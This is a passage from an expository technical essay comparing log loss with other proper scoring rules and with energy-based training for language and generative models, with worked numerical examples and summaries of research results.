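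They also tested language models as compressors on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The models worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes, while in this table the conventional programs worked on whole files. The numbers are compressed sizes as percentages of the original sizes.

| | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
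| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2, counting its parameters | 1,408.9 | 1,453.4 | 1,423.1 |

Llama 2, trained mostly on text, compressed images and sound better than the specialised formats did. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, did better still, compressing images to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. The small transformer, trained on a tenth of the Wikipedia file, more than doubled the size of both.

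The last row shows what the receiver needs to decode the file. Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which is more than compressing one gigabyte of data could ever save. An alternative is to send the training program and have both sides train the model as the data arrive, but Delétang and colleagues did not test this because of the computation required.

The experiment shows how much structure these models can predict, but it doesn't compare log loss with other training losses, because all the models were trained on log loss. The coding argument, however, is exact. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), compression with arithmetic coding depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions, and log loss measures that quality in the same units as file size. Anyone who doesn't care about file size needs another reason to care about log loss.

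### The cost of averaging 1,000 models

Log loss also makes it cheap to be unsure which model to use. Take 1,000 models and average the probabilities that they give to the entire data set. The average is at least a thousandth of its largest term:

$$\bar q(\text{data}) = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{1000} q_k(\text{data}) \;\ge\; \frac{q_{\text{best}}(\text{data})}{1000}$$

Taking negative logarithms gives

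$$-\log_2 \bar q(\text{data}) \;\le\; -\log_2 q_{\text{best}}(\text{data}) + \log_2 1000$$

and $\log_2 1000$ is 9.97. The mixture loses at most about 10 bits to the best of the 1,000 models in total, whether the data cover ten days or a million. Over a million days, that is 0.00001 bits per day.

The mixture forecasts one day at a time, starting with equal weights. After each day, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that day's weather, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For models A and B on the ten days from earlier, the mixture's total log loss is 0.16 bits higher than that of B, the better model, which is within the one-bit bound. The final weights are 44% for A and 56% for B.

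The proof assumes nothing about the source of the data, and none of the models has to be correct. But the guarantee is only relative to the models in the mixture, so a mixture of 1,000 bad models can be bad. The weights can also be unequal, in which case the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a model with weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Delétang and colleagues describe the extreme case, Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which mixes every computable predictor and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any one of them by at most $\ell$ bits. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so it serves as an ideal.

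Other losses allow similar bounds if they are mixable. This means that for some positive number $\eta$ and any weighted set of forecasts $q_k$, a single forecast $q$ exists such that

$$e^{-\eta L(q,y)} \;\ge\; \sum_k w_k\, e^{-\eta L(q_k,y)}$$

for every outcome $y$. Repeating the argument above with $e^{-\eta L}$ in place of the probabilities limits the total excess to $(\ln 1000)/\eta$. For log loss, $\eta$ is 1 and the forecast is the weighted average. For the binary Brier loss, $\eta$ is 2 and the excess is at most 3.45, though the required forecast is generally not the plain average. The mixture bound is therefore a good property of log loss but not a unique one.

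### Does a low log loss guarantee other low losses?

A forecaster may not know how people will use a forecast. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for a large class of binary losses, a small excess log loss guarantees a small excess under every loss in the class:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; C \times \text{KL divergence}$$

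The constant $C$ depends on the loss but not on the forecast or the true probability. For the squared error $(1-q)^2$, $C$ can be 1. If the true chance of rain is 30% and the forecast is 20%, the excess squared error is 0.010 and the KL divergence is 0.028 nats.

A loss's excess is its expected value minus the minimum, which is reached when the forecast equals the true probability. For a broad class of binary losses, some multiple of the excess log loss is always at least as large as the loss's own excess. The loss must be strictly proper, convex in the forecast and three times continuously differentiable. It must also be zero for a certain and correct forecast and carry no expected penalty for mistakes about impossible events. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, sketch a proof that compares slopes. When the true probability is $p$, the expected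 loss at a forecast $q$ has a slope of $(q-p)\,w(q)$, where the weight $w$ is 2 for squared error and $1/(q(1-q))$ for log loss. Convexity limits how fast $w$ can grow as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, and a large enough multiple of the log-loss weight exceeds it everywhere. Both excess losses are zero at $q = p$, so the same multiple works for the excess losses.

The "boosting loss", which some classifiers use, is not convex in $q$, and the guarantee fails for it. If an event has a 50% chance and the forecast is one in a million, the KL divergence is 6.2 nats, but the excess boosting loss is 998. The 0-1 loss is neither smooth nor strictly proper and needs separate bounds. For three or more outcomes, the proof of the inequality covers narrower classes of losses, including squared error.

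The bound also works in only one direction, so forecasts can have an infinite KL divergence and still be good by another measure, as the paper's test on Australian rain forecasts illustrates. In 33,134 forecasts from April 2016, the official probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0676 but an infinite log loss, because it sometimes rained after a forecast of zero chance. A simple correction, fitted to January's forecasts by minimising log loss, reduced the log loss on the April data to 0.234 and left the squared error almost unchanged at 0.0675.

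The theorem also does not imply that the model with the lowest log loss is the best for another purpose. If every model in the family has a large KL divergence from the truth, the guarantee is weak, and another model in the family may have the lowest squared error.

### Optimal predictions for an infinite sequence

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, compares losses by how strict they are about optimality. A computable algorithm predicts each outcome in an endless yes-or-no sequence from the ones before. The benchmark, called predictive complexity, is roughly the total loss of an ideal strategy with unlimited time to compute. An algorithm is optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds the benchmark by more than some fixed amount. For log loss, this matches the standard definition of a random sequence in algorithmic randomness theory, meaning that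 the algorithm's predictions capture every computable pattern and leave only noise.

Vovk proves that an algorithm that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under every computable, proper, mixable loss. But an algorithm can be optimal under Brier or spherical loss without being optimal under log loss. For example, suppose it never rains, and on day $t$ an algorithm gives rain a probability of $1/(t+1)^{3/4}$. Its total Brier loss, the sum of its squared errors, never reaches 1.62. Its total log loss is about 37 nats after 10,000 days and 397 after 100 million, and it grows without limit. An algorithm that always gives rain zero probability has no loss, and the first algorithm stays within a constant of that under Brier loss but not under log loss, so it is optimal only under Brier loss.

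Vovk concludes that log loss is the "most selective" and recommends it over the other two. However, the difference arises only for probabilities close to 0 or 1. If an algorithm keeps its predictions between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, it is optimal for the same sequences under all smooth losses of this kind. The theorem also concerns infinite sequences and an ideal that no program can compute, so it does not establish which loss will train a better network on a finite data set.

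### One confident error

Sensitivity to extreme probabilities is also the main complaint against log loss. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, giving the correct answer a probability of 90% on 999 of them and $10^{-50}$ on the other. The 999 good forecasts have a total log loss of 105 nats, and the bad one has 115. Under the Brier loss, the good forecasts total 20 and the bad one adds 2, the maximum for one forecast.

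*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) therefore trains a small model for making fast decisions on a mixture of log loss and Brier loss. Users compare the model's probabilities with a threshold, and the Brier loss penalises errors in those probabilities while keeping the penalty for rare confident mistakes bounded.

The log loss heavily penalizes a forecast that gave the actual outcome a tiny probability, and whether that is a fault depends on the use. The penalty is right for compression, because an outcome with a stated probability of $10^{-50}$ takes 166 bits to encode. A bounded loss barely distinguishes very small probabilities. If a dam fails after a forecast of one in a thousand, the Brier loss is 1.996, and after a forecast of one in a billion it is 2.000. The log losses are 6.9 and 20.7 nats. An insurer would want the loss to separate those two forecasts, but someone whose data set has many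 wrong labels might not.

Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, turn the complaint into a formal requirement. Besides strict propriety, they want three things from a loss:

- A model far from the truth should have a clearly higher expected loss than the true distribution.
- It should also have a higher loss on a modest sample, with high probability.
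- A model's average loss on a modest sample should be close to its expected loss.

Log loss fails the last of these requirements. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of one in a thousand and a model gives it a probability of $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. This outcome adds 1,000 nats to the expected loss, yet about 90% of samples of 100 draws don't contain it. Since log loss is the only local, strictly proper loss, no local loss can meet all the requirements for every possible model.

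Their solution is to consider only calibrated distributions, which they define as those where the outcomes given probability $t$ have a true probability of $t$ on average. If the true chances of sun, cloud and rain are 50%, 30% and 20%, a forecast of 50%, 25% and 25% is calibrated, because the true chances of cloud and rain average 25%. A forecast of certain sun is not calibrated, because the true chance of sun is only 50%. Among calibrated distributions, even the negative of the probability assigned to the actual outcome is a strictly proper loss. The locality theorem no longer applies, because its proof relies on moving small amounts of probability freely between outcomes, and most such moves destroy calibration.

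With this restriction, many local losses meet all the requirements. They include log loss and the "log log loss", $\ln\ln(1/q)$, which grows far more slowly as outcomes become less likely. The number of samples required with these losses grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

One experiment modelled English words, with 12% French and German words mixed in, by predicting each letter from the previous two. A model trained on log loss produced samples such as "brappost", "hild" and "ther". Another model had a higher log loss (12.26 against 11.25) but a lower log log loss (2.18 against 2.22). It fitted common words better by sacrificing its fit to foreign ones, and its samples included "to", "the", "not" and "of".

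This is a good reason to consider other losses when a simple model cannot fit everything. The proposal is incomplete as a general replacement for log loss because training does not ensure calibration, and nobody can check calibration exactly without knowing the true distribution. The results also extend to approximate calibration, which relaxes the requirement, but the model must still meet it.

### Language models trained with other scores

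If several losses share the same ideal solution, the choice between them depends on how training proceeds toward it. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with log, Brier and spherical loss. On all three data sets, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and finished best, followed by those trained with spherical and then Brier loss.

They suggest that log loss has larger slopes early in training, and the softmax formula supports this. If a new model gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, the slope of the log loss with respect to the correct token's score is almost −1. The slope of the Brier loss is only about −0.00004, because it includes the token's probability as a factor. Their experiments also used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

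The ranking reversed when they trained with log loss first and then switched to Brier or spherical loss, keeping the total number of training steps the same. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 27.61 with log loss throughout, 28.01 after switching to Brier and 28.07 after switching to spherical. The gains were larger when they taught LLaMA models to follow instructions. Brier loss raised the average BLEU score on four translation tasks from 17.6 to 20.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20.7 to 22.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Results on open-ended questions were mixed, with log loss ahead in writing, role-play and science.

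During the later stage of the translation experiment, BLEU scores improved while the models' log loss got substantially worse, which shows that the model with the lowest log loss need not produce the best output. The results do not show that Brier loss gives a more accurate distribution, because BLEU measures the quality of a model's translations, not its probabilities.

One of the fixes for these other losses also brought back the logarithm. Engineers often use label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every wrong token. With 100 labels and 10% smoothing, a model that leaves no probability on the wrong labels has an infinite log loss, but its spherical score falls only from 0.9011 to 0.9010. For models already trained with smoothing, switching to plain Brier loss lowered average BLEU on ten small translation tasks from 33.91 to 33.63. Adding a log penalty for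 tokens with too little probability raised it to 34.49.

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, found a similar dependence on the training method. They trained three language models on a small set of Wikipedia articles and compared the generated text with human writing using Mauve, where higher scores are better. On test articles from the same set, log loss scored higher than Brier loss for all three models (0.83, 0.74 and 0.82, against 0.71, 0.71 and 0.79). They then inserted random synonyms into the preceding text, both in training and in generation. With this change, Brier loss matched or beat log loss in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set. Several of the differences were within the margin of error, but on web text GPT-2 scored 0.67 with Brier loss and 0.57 with log loss.

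Other researchers now use squared scores in later stages of training. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text through continuous vectors, and *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) applies the Brier score to the distribution of a model's final answers to reasoning problems. The evidence so far favours log loss for learning a distribution over text from scratch, but once a model has learned most of that distribution, another proper loss can sometimes improve its output.

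## What does it cost to require a normalised model?

To turn scores into probabilities, a model has to divide each score by the sum of the scores for every possible outcome. That sum has three terms for three kinds of weather, but for sentences or photographs it usually has more terms than any computer could add up, and some researchers have proposed doing without the sum.

Their alternative is the energy-based model, which gives each configuration $x$ of the data a number $E(x)$, its energy. Configurations that fit well have low energy and those that fit badly have high energy. The energies need not sum to anything. One can still convert them into probabilities with the partition function $Z$:

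$$q(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}e^{-E(x')}$$

This is the softmax function with minus the energy as the score. Any strictly positive distribution $q$ can be written in this form by setting $E(x)=-\ln q(x)$, which makes $Z$ equal to one. Computing $Z$ becomes a problem when the energies are learned by a network.

### What training does to the energies

The log loss of one example is $E(x)+\ln Z$. To lower it, training needs its slope with respect to each parameter $\theta$. The slope of the second term is

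$$\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x'}e^{-E(x')}\left(-\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right)=-\sum_{x'}q(x')\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}$$

so the slope of the whole loss is

$$\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}-\sum_{x'}q(x')\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}$$

Training moves against this slope, so the first term lowers the energy of the observed example, and the second raises the energy of every configuration in proportion to its probability under the model. The two terms cancel on average once the model's distribution matches the data. Bridle's slopes for the softmax are the simplest case, in which each outcome's energy is a parameter.

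To compute its normalising constant $Z$ exactly, a model that scores whole texts must sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ texts of 100 tokens, or about $8\times10^{469}$. A machine that had scored $10^{18}$ texts per second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4\times10^{35}$ of them. A next-token model instead normalises over the 50,000 tokens at each of the 100 positions, which takes only five million scores. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the next-token model to paying a debt in small instalments and the whole-text model to owing the same debt all at once.

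The second term of the slope is an average over the model's distribution, so one could estimate it from samples instead of computing the full sum. But drawing the samples is also hard. The usual method starts from some configuration and makes a long series of small random changes. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that these changes mostly have to happen one after another, and in practice nobody runs the series long enough for the samples to follow the model's distribution exactly.

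### The case for leaving energies unnormalised

Choosing the answer with the lowest energy does not require $Z$, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models* (LeCun and Huang, 2005) builds its argument on this. A robot facing an obstacle must turn left or right, and has little use for a distribution over steering angles. Many energy functions have their lowest point at the right answer, but only one or a few maximise the likelihood, so learning to make the decision is a less constrained problem than learning the distribution. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) says that probabilistic modelling "comes with a high price" and advises against it wherever the application can do without it.

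Some energy functions cannot become probabilities at any price. LeCun and Huang trained two networks to compute $y=x^2-\tfrac12$. Writing $f(x)$ for a network's output, the first used the energy $(y-f(x))^2$ and the second used $\tanh\big((y-f(x))^2\big)$, which levels off at 1. Suppose both have learned the function perfectly. For $x=1$ the right answer is 0.5, and the energies of some candidate answers are:

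| Candidate $y$ | Squared energy | Its exponential $e^{-E}$ | Tanh energy | Its exponential $e^{-E}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.762 | 0.467 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.368 |
| 10.5 | 100 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | 1.000 | 0.368 |

Both energies are lowest at 0.5, so both networks give the correct answer. For the squared energy, $e^{-E}$ (where $E$ is the energy) shrinks fast enough that the area under it is finite, at 1.77, and dividing by that area gives a Gaussian. For the tanh energy, $e^{-E}$ never falls below 0.368, so a range of width 1,000 adds at least 368 to $Z$, and over the whole number line $Z$ is infinite.

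Restricting $y$ to the range from −10 to 10 would make $Z$ finite, at about 8.2, but the resulting distribution would put only 19% of its probability within 1 of the correct answer. Multiplying the energy by a large constant would sharpen this distribution, but no constant makes $Z$ finite on the unrestricted line. The example proves that a system can decide perfectly without having any probabilistic counterpart, but not that such systems learn better.

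LeCun and Huang's evidence on that point is weak. They trained a network to sort photographs of toys into five categories, treating the angle of view as a hidden variable and using a loss that needs no partition function. It misclassified 6.3% of the test images, compared with 6.8% for a similar network trained on squared error, but the two systems differed in structure as well as in loss. Five categories and 162 views also make only 810 combinations, so normalising would have taken little computation.

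### Collapsed energies and incompatible scales

In a normalised model, raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others. An unnormalised model does not have this constraint, and the most obvious loss for training it, the energy of the correct answer, can fail completely.

LeCun and colleagues demonstrated the failure on 200 examples of $y=x^2$. When the energy was $|f(x)-y|$, minimising the energy of the correct answers worked, because this energy is V-shaped and moving the point of the V towards the right answer raises the energy of most others. They then passed $y$ through a second network and used the distance between the two networks' outputs as the energy. Within nine passes through the data, both networks gave the same constant output for every input, so every answer, right or wrong, had an energy close to zero.

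The two cases differ in $Z$. For the V-shaped energy, $Z$ is the same whatever the prediction, so leaving it out of the loss changes nothing. Grünwald called this property "simple". With a second network, $Z$ can change, and the omitted term would have raised the energy of wrong answers.

Restoring that term prevented the collapse. The energies took the right shape after 11 passes with NLL, compared with 34 for a loss that raises the energy of only the lowest-energy wrong answer. Each NLL step took more computation, however, because LeCun and colleagues approximated the integral by evaluating the energy at 20 points, while the other loss needed two evaluations plus the search for the wrong answer. Preventing collapse therefore requires raising the energy of wrong answers, which full normalisation does, but so do margin losses such as the hinge loss.

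Separately trained models are harder to combine without probabilities, because energies come in arbitrary units and nothing in the training of either model makes their units match. Suppose a robot adds the energies from a camera model and a map model, then turns in the direction with the lower total. The camera model gives "left" an energy of 1 and "right" an energy of 2, while the map model gives them 30 and 20. The totals are 31 and 22, so the robot turns right. Dividing all the map model's energies by 100 would not change any decision based on that model alone, but the totals would become 1.3 and 2.2, and the robot would turn left.

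According to LeCun and colleagues, the only consistent way to combine such outputs is to turn them into normalised distributions. Normalising after training isn't enough, because the probabilities depend on the scale of the energies. The map model's original energies give "right" a probability of 99.995%, and the rescaled ones give it 52.5%. Training on log loss sets the scale, because a model that is too confident or too hesitant has a higher loss. LeCun and Huang accept that probabilities have an advantage when separate parts must be combined, but reply that a system trained as a whole, from raw input to final decision, has no separate parts to combine.

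### Models with a tractable normaliser

Many designers keep the probabilities and choose a model whose partition function is easy to compute. Each choice restricts the model in some way.

Next-token models normalise each step, and by the chain rule this normalises the whole text. The model must then generate its output one token at a time, which *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) describes as a bottleneck for images and raw audio, where a single example has very many parts. There is also a subtle gap in the argument. Suppose a model ends its text at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$. Every step is properly normalised, but the chance that the text never ends is

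$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12$$

so the probabilities of all finite texts sum to only one half. Setting a maximum length, as Blondel and colleagues do, closes the gap.

Invertible flows are for continuous data. A flow starts with a simple density, such as a Gaussian over $z$, and passes $z$ through a function that the model learns. If the function is invertible, each $x$ comes from exactly one $z$, and

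$$\ln q(x)=\ln p(z)+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the function squeezes or stretches space near $x$. For example, if $x=2z+3$, the function stretches everything to twice its width, so the density halves. The total area stays at one, so the model needs no partition function. However, the function cannot discard or add dimensions, and its determinant must be quick to compute. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, a general determinant would take on the order of $10^{15}$ operations. Designers therefore build flows from layers that make the determinant simpler. For instance, if each output depends only on the matching input and earlier ones, the determinant is a product of single terms.

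A conditional random field labels the parts of a sequence, such as the words of a sentence with their parts of speech. Its energy is a sum of terms, each involving the input and two neighbouring labels. With 10 possible labels and 20 words there are $10^{20}$ labellings, but the sum over them can be computed in small pieces. For each label of the second word, the program adds up the ten possibilities for the first word and stores the total. It then uses those ten totals for the third word, and so on. The calculation takes 19 steps of 100 terms each. However, distant labels can influence each other only through the labels between them. If the links between labels form loops, this procedure gives only an approximation and may not converge.

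### Label bias

A conditional random field normalises once, over complete labellings. Normalising at every step instead can prevent evidence from affecting which labelling is chosen.

Suppose a program must decide whether a handwritten word is "pin" or "pen". It reads one letter at a time and moves through a series of states, with a separate "p" state for each word. After the first letter, it gives the "pin" path 60% and the "pen" path 40%, because "pin" was more common in its training data. The second letter is clearly an "e". But each "p" state has only one exit, to "i" for "pin" and to "e" for "pen", and the probabilities of a state's exits must sum to one. Each exit therefore has a probability of 100% whatever the image shows, so the program still gives "pin" 60%.

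If the program normalises only at the end, the second step can score "i" at 0.1 and "e" at 5. The products are $0.6\times0.1=0.06$ for "pin" and $0.4\times5=2$ for "pen", which makes "pen" 97% probable.

LeCun and colleagues credit Léon Bottou with first describing this problem, now called label bias. More generally, paths through states with few exits tend to receive too much probability, because each exit is weighed only against others from the same state. LeCun and colleagues conclude that a designer should normalise as late and as seldom as possible, since each normalisation may mishandle an unforeseen input.

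The conclusion is too strong for a model that has all the evidence before it starts. If the program could look at the second letter while choosing between the two paths, it could give "pen" 97% immediately, and the single exits would do no harm. A language model can read the entire prompt before it produces its first token, so its difficulty is instead that the first step has to account for everything the later steps would have contributed.

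### Noise-contrastive estimation and score matching

It is also possible to train an energy-based model without ever computing $Z$. Noise-contrastive estimation does so by turning density estimation into a yes-or-no question. One mixes the real data with an equal number of fake examples from a known noise distribution $n(x)$, and trains the model to tell them apart. If the model gives $x$ a positive score $s(x)$, its probability that $x$ is real is

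$$\frac{s(x)}{s(x)+n(x)}$$

The true probability has the same form, with the data distribution $p(x)$ in place of $s(x)$. Log loss is strictly proper, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best score is $p(x)$. In the town where the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 50%, 30% and 20%, suppose the noise gives each a probability of one third. A sunny example is then real with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.333)$, or 60%. Only a score of 0.5 produces this probability. The same reasoning gives 0.3 for cloud and 0.2 for rain, so the scores sum to one although nothing required them to.

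The method works best when the noise resembles the data. Random strings of words are so easy to distinguish from English that a model can do so without learning much about English.

Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005, removes $Z$ by differentiating. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, the slope of $\ln q(x)$ with respect to $x$ is $-E'(x)$, which we can call $m(x)$. Ideally $m$ would match the slope of the log-density of the data, so the natural loss is half the average squared difference between them. The slope for the data is unknown, but it matters only through its product with $m$, and integration by parts turns the average of that product into minus the average of $m'(x)$, provided that the density fades to zero at the edges. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore the average over the data of

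$$\tfrac12 m(x)^2+m'(x)$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, this is the average of $(x-\mu)^2/(2v^2)-1/v$. On the five temperature readings from earlier (18, 19, 20, 21 and 32 degrees), it is lowest at a mean of 22 and a variance of 26. Maximum likelihood gives the same values but needs the normalising factor $\sqrt{2\pi v}$ to find them.

In this form score matching needs continuous data, because a slope between words has no meaning. It is also nearly insensitive to the relative size of separate clusters. If two groups lie far apart, the slopes inside each group are almost the same whether that group holds 50% or 90% of the data.

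Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, note that both methods extract less information from the same amount of data than maximum likelihood does. In their pilot experiments, energy-based language models trained with noise-contrastive estimation had worse perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) on new text than comparable next-token models. They could not tell whether the model design, the noise, the training method or local optima was the cause. They had better results with a hybrid, which multiplied a trained next-token model's probability for each text by a learned correction, $e^{g(x)}$. This improved perplexity by a small but statistically significant amount on three data sets and with two types of network.

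More recent energy-based language models still require a lot of computation. Energy-based transformers start with a guess at the next token and repeatedly adjust it to lower its energy. According to *Transformers Energized*, they needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary transformers to reach the same perplexity. Their perplexity improved 3% faster as computation increased, but at that rate, closing a tenfold gap would take an enormous increase in scale.

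### The energy score

Some models can produce samples but cannot compute the probability of a given output. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* trains one such model, CALM. A separate network compresses each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and can recover over 99.9% of the tokens from it. The language model then predicts the next vector instead of the next token, so it takes a quarter as many steps. A softmax over groups of four tokens would need about $6\times10^{18}$ entries, and a softmax over the vectors is impossible because they are continuous and cannot be listed.

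The training loss is the energy score, which despite its name involves no energy function $E(x)$. It compares samples by distance. If $a$ and $b$ are independent samples from the model and $y$ is the actual outcome, the loss is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|a-y\|-\mathbb{E}\,\|a-b\|$$

The first term rewards samples that land near the outcome, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that always produces 0.5 has an expected loss of 1, and so does one that always produces 0. A model that produces 0 and 1 equally often has an expected loss of $1-0.5=0.5$. No other distribution does as well, because the energy score is strictly proper. CALM estimates the loss at each step from eight of its own samples and 100 noisy copies of the correct vector.

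This table compares CALM with ordinary transformers. BrierLM is the sample-based Brier score described earlier, where higher is better.

| | Parameters | Training operations ($10^{20}$) | Operations per generated token ($10^8$) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Large transformer | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
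| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM-M used 44% less computation in training than the small transformer and 34% less in generation, but scored slightly lower. CALM-XL used 13% and 37% less than the large transformer, and also scored lower. These savings come from taking fewer steps. When each vector held only one token, CALM used more computation than an ordinary transformer and scored lower, so giving up likelihood was a disadvantage, but the benefit of larger steps outweighed it.

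It also made lowering a model's "temperature" awkward. Users often do this to make the output more predictable, normally by rescaling the scores before the softmax, but CALM has no such scores. To sample at a temperature of one half, its exact method draws two samples, keeps the result if they are identical, and otherwise starts again. At lower temperatures more samples must match, so the paper also offers a faster approximation.

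### What next-token models can represent

The chain rule splits any distribution over texts into next-token predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions these predictions are infeasible to compute, even though scoring a complete text is easy.

Their example uses logical formulas over variables that are true or false. Each text is a formula followed by a list of values for its variables. A text of length $\ell$ has a weight of $(1/3)^{\ell+1}$ if the values make the formula true, and zero otherwise. A complete text can be checked quickly by substituting the values into the formula.

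To give "true" the right probability as the first value after the formula, a next-token model has to determine whether any solution begins with "true". Any formula can be extended, by adding a new variable at the front, into a larger one that holds either when all the variables are false or when the new variable is true and the original formula holds. The larger formula always has a solution, but a solution beginning with "true" exists only if the original formula has a solution. A model that predicts this one value correctly can therefore solve any satisfiability problem, a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to search.

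The theorem assumes, as computer scientists widely believe, that no compact, fast program can solve all such problems, even with a moderate amount of stored advice. If so, the number of parameters or the running time of a next-token model must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, however much data and computation go into training. Even estimating the probabilities to within a constant factor is too hard. If the model gives every text a positive probability, it will rank some impossible texts at least as high as possible ones.

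Blondel and colleagues seem to prove the opposite, that next-token models and energy-based models are equivalent. Let $r(c,y)$ be what token $y$ adds to minus the energy of a text when it follows the context $c$. Define a new score for each token by working backwards from the end of the text:

$$a(c,y)=r(c,y)+\ln\sum_{y'}e^{a(cy,\,y')}$$

Here $cy$ is the context with $y$ added, and the score for the final token is $r$. Applying the softmax to these scores gives exactly the next-token probabilities of the energy-based model. In the handwriting example, the first step alone favours "pin" by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding the logarithm of what comes later changes the comparison to 0.06 for "pin" against 2 for "pen", so the step-by-step program now gives "pen" its 97%.

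The lowest attainable NLL is therefore the same for both kinds of model, and next-token prediction can in principle train a model to take the future into account. Blondel and colleagues checked this with artificial languages small enough for them to compute $Z$ exactly. Both kinds reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

The two results are compatible because Blondel and colleagues allow the scores to be any function, as if the model could store a separate number for every context, whereas Lin and colleagues consider what a model of reasonable size can compute. The correction term contains a sum over all possible continuations, so converting an energy-based model into a next-token model takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the length of the text. For the reverse conversion, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Blondel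 and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token model has to do this extra computation, but the languages they used were too small to show how large it becomes.

Lin and colleagues set out the available compromises:

| | Compact parameters | Fast to score a text | Fast to sample and normalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next-token model with hidden steps | Yes | No | Yes |
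| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the first of these is subject to their theorem. It is unclear how much the theorem matters for ordinary text, since it concerns the hardest cases as texts grow longer, and people who write down the solution to a puzzle have usually worked it out beforehand. A next-token model can do something similar by writing intermediate steps before its answer. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites several theoretical results showing that such steps extend what these models can compute. The steps must come before the answer, because anything written afterwards can't help compute it. But the probability of the answer is then a sum over every series of steps that could lead to it, and for long series that sum is as infeasible to compute as $Z$.

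## What goes wrong with zero probabilities and with continuous data?

The log loss is infinite if a model assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs. Training on NLL therefore pushes the model to spread its probability over everything the data might contain, even if that means also covering things that never occur. Researchers call this mass-covering.

In a simple example, the data come from two equally common Gaussian groups, centred at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and the model is a single Gaussian. Its expected log loss is lowest when it matches the mean and variance of the data, which are 0 and 10 (1 from the spread within each group, plus 9 from the squared distance between each group's centre and 0). The fitted Gaussian peaks at 0, where its density is about 28 times the true density. It puts 25% of its probability between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. A Gaussian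 that matched the right-hand group and ignored the other would produce more realistic samples, but its expected log loss would be 10.42 nats instead of 2.57.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a Gaussian to a similar mixture using several measures of the difference between distributions. The KL divergence gave the wide fit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence and maximum mean discrepancy gave a Gaussian that covered one group well and ignored other parts of the data. Which fit is better depends on the use. Compression needs enough probability on every plausible image, whereas a program that fills in the missing part of a photograph may need only one plausible answer.

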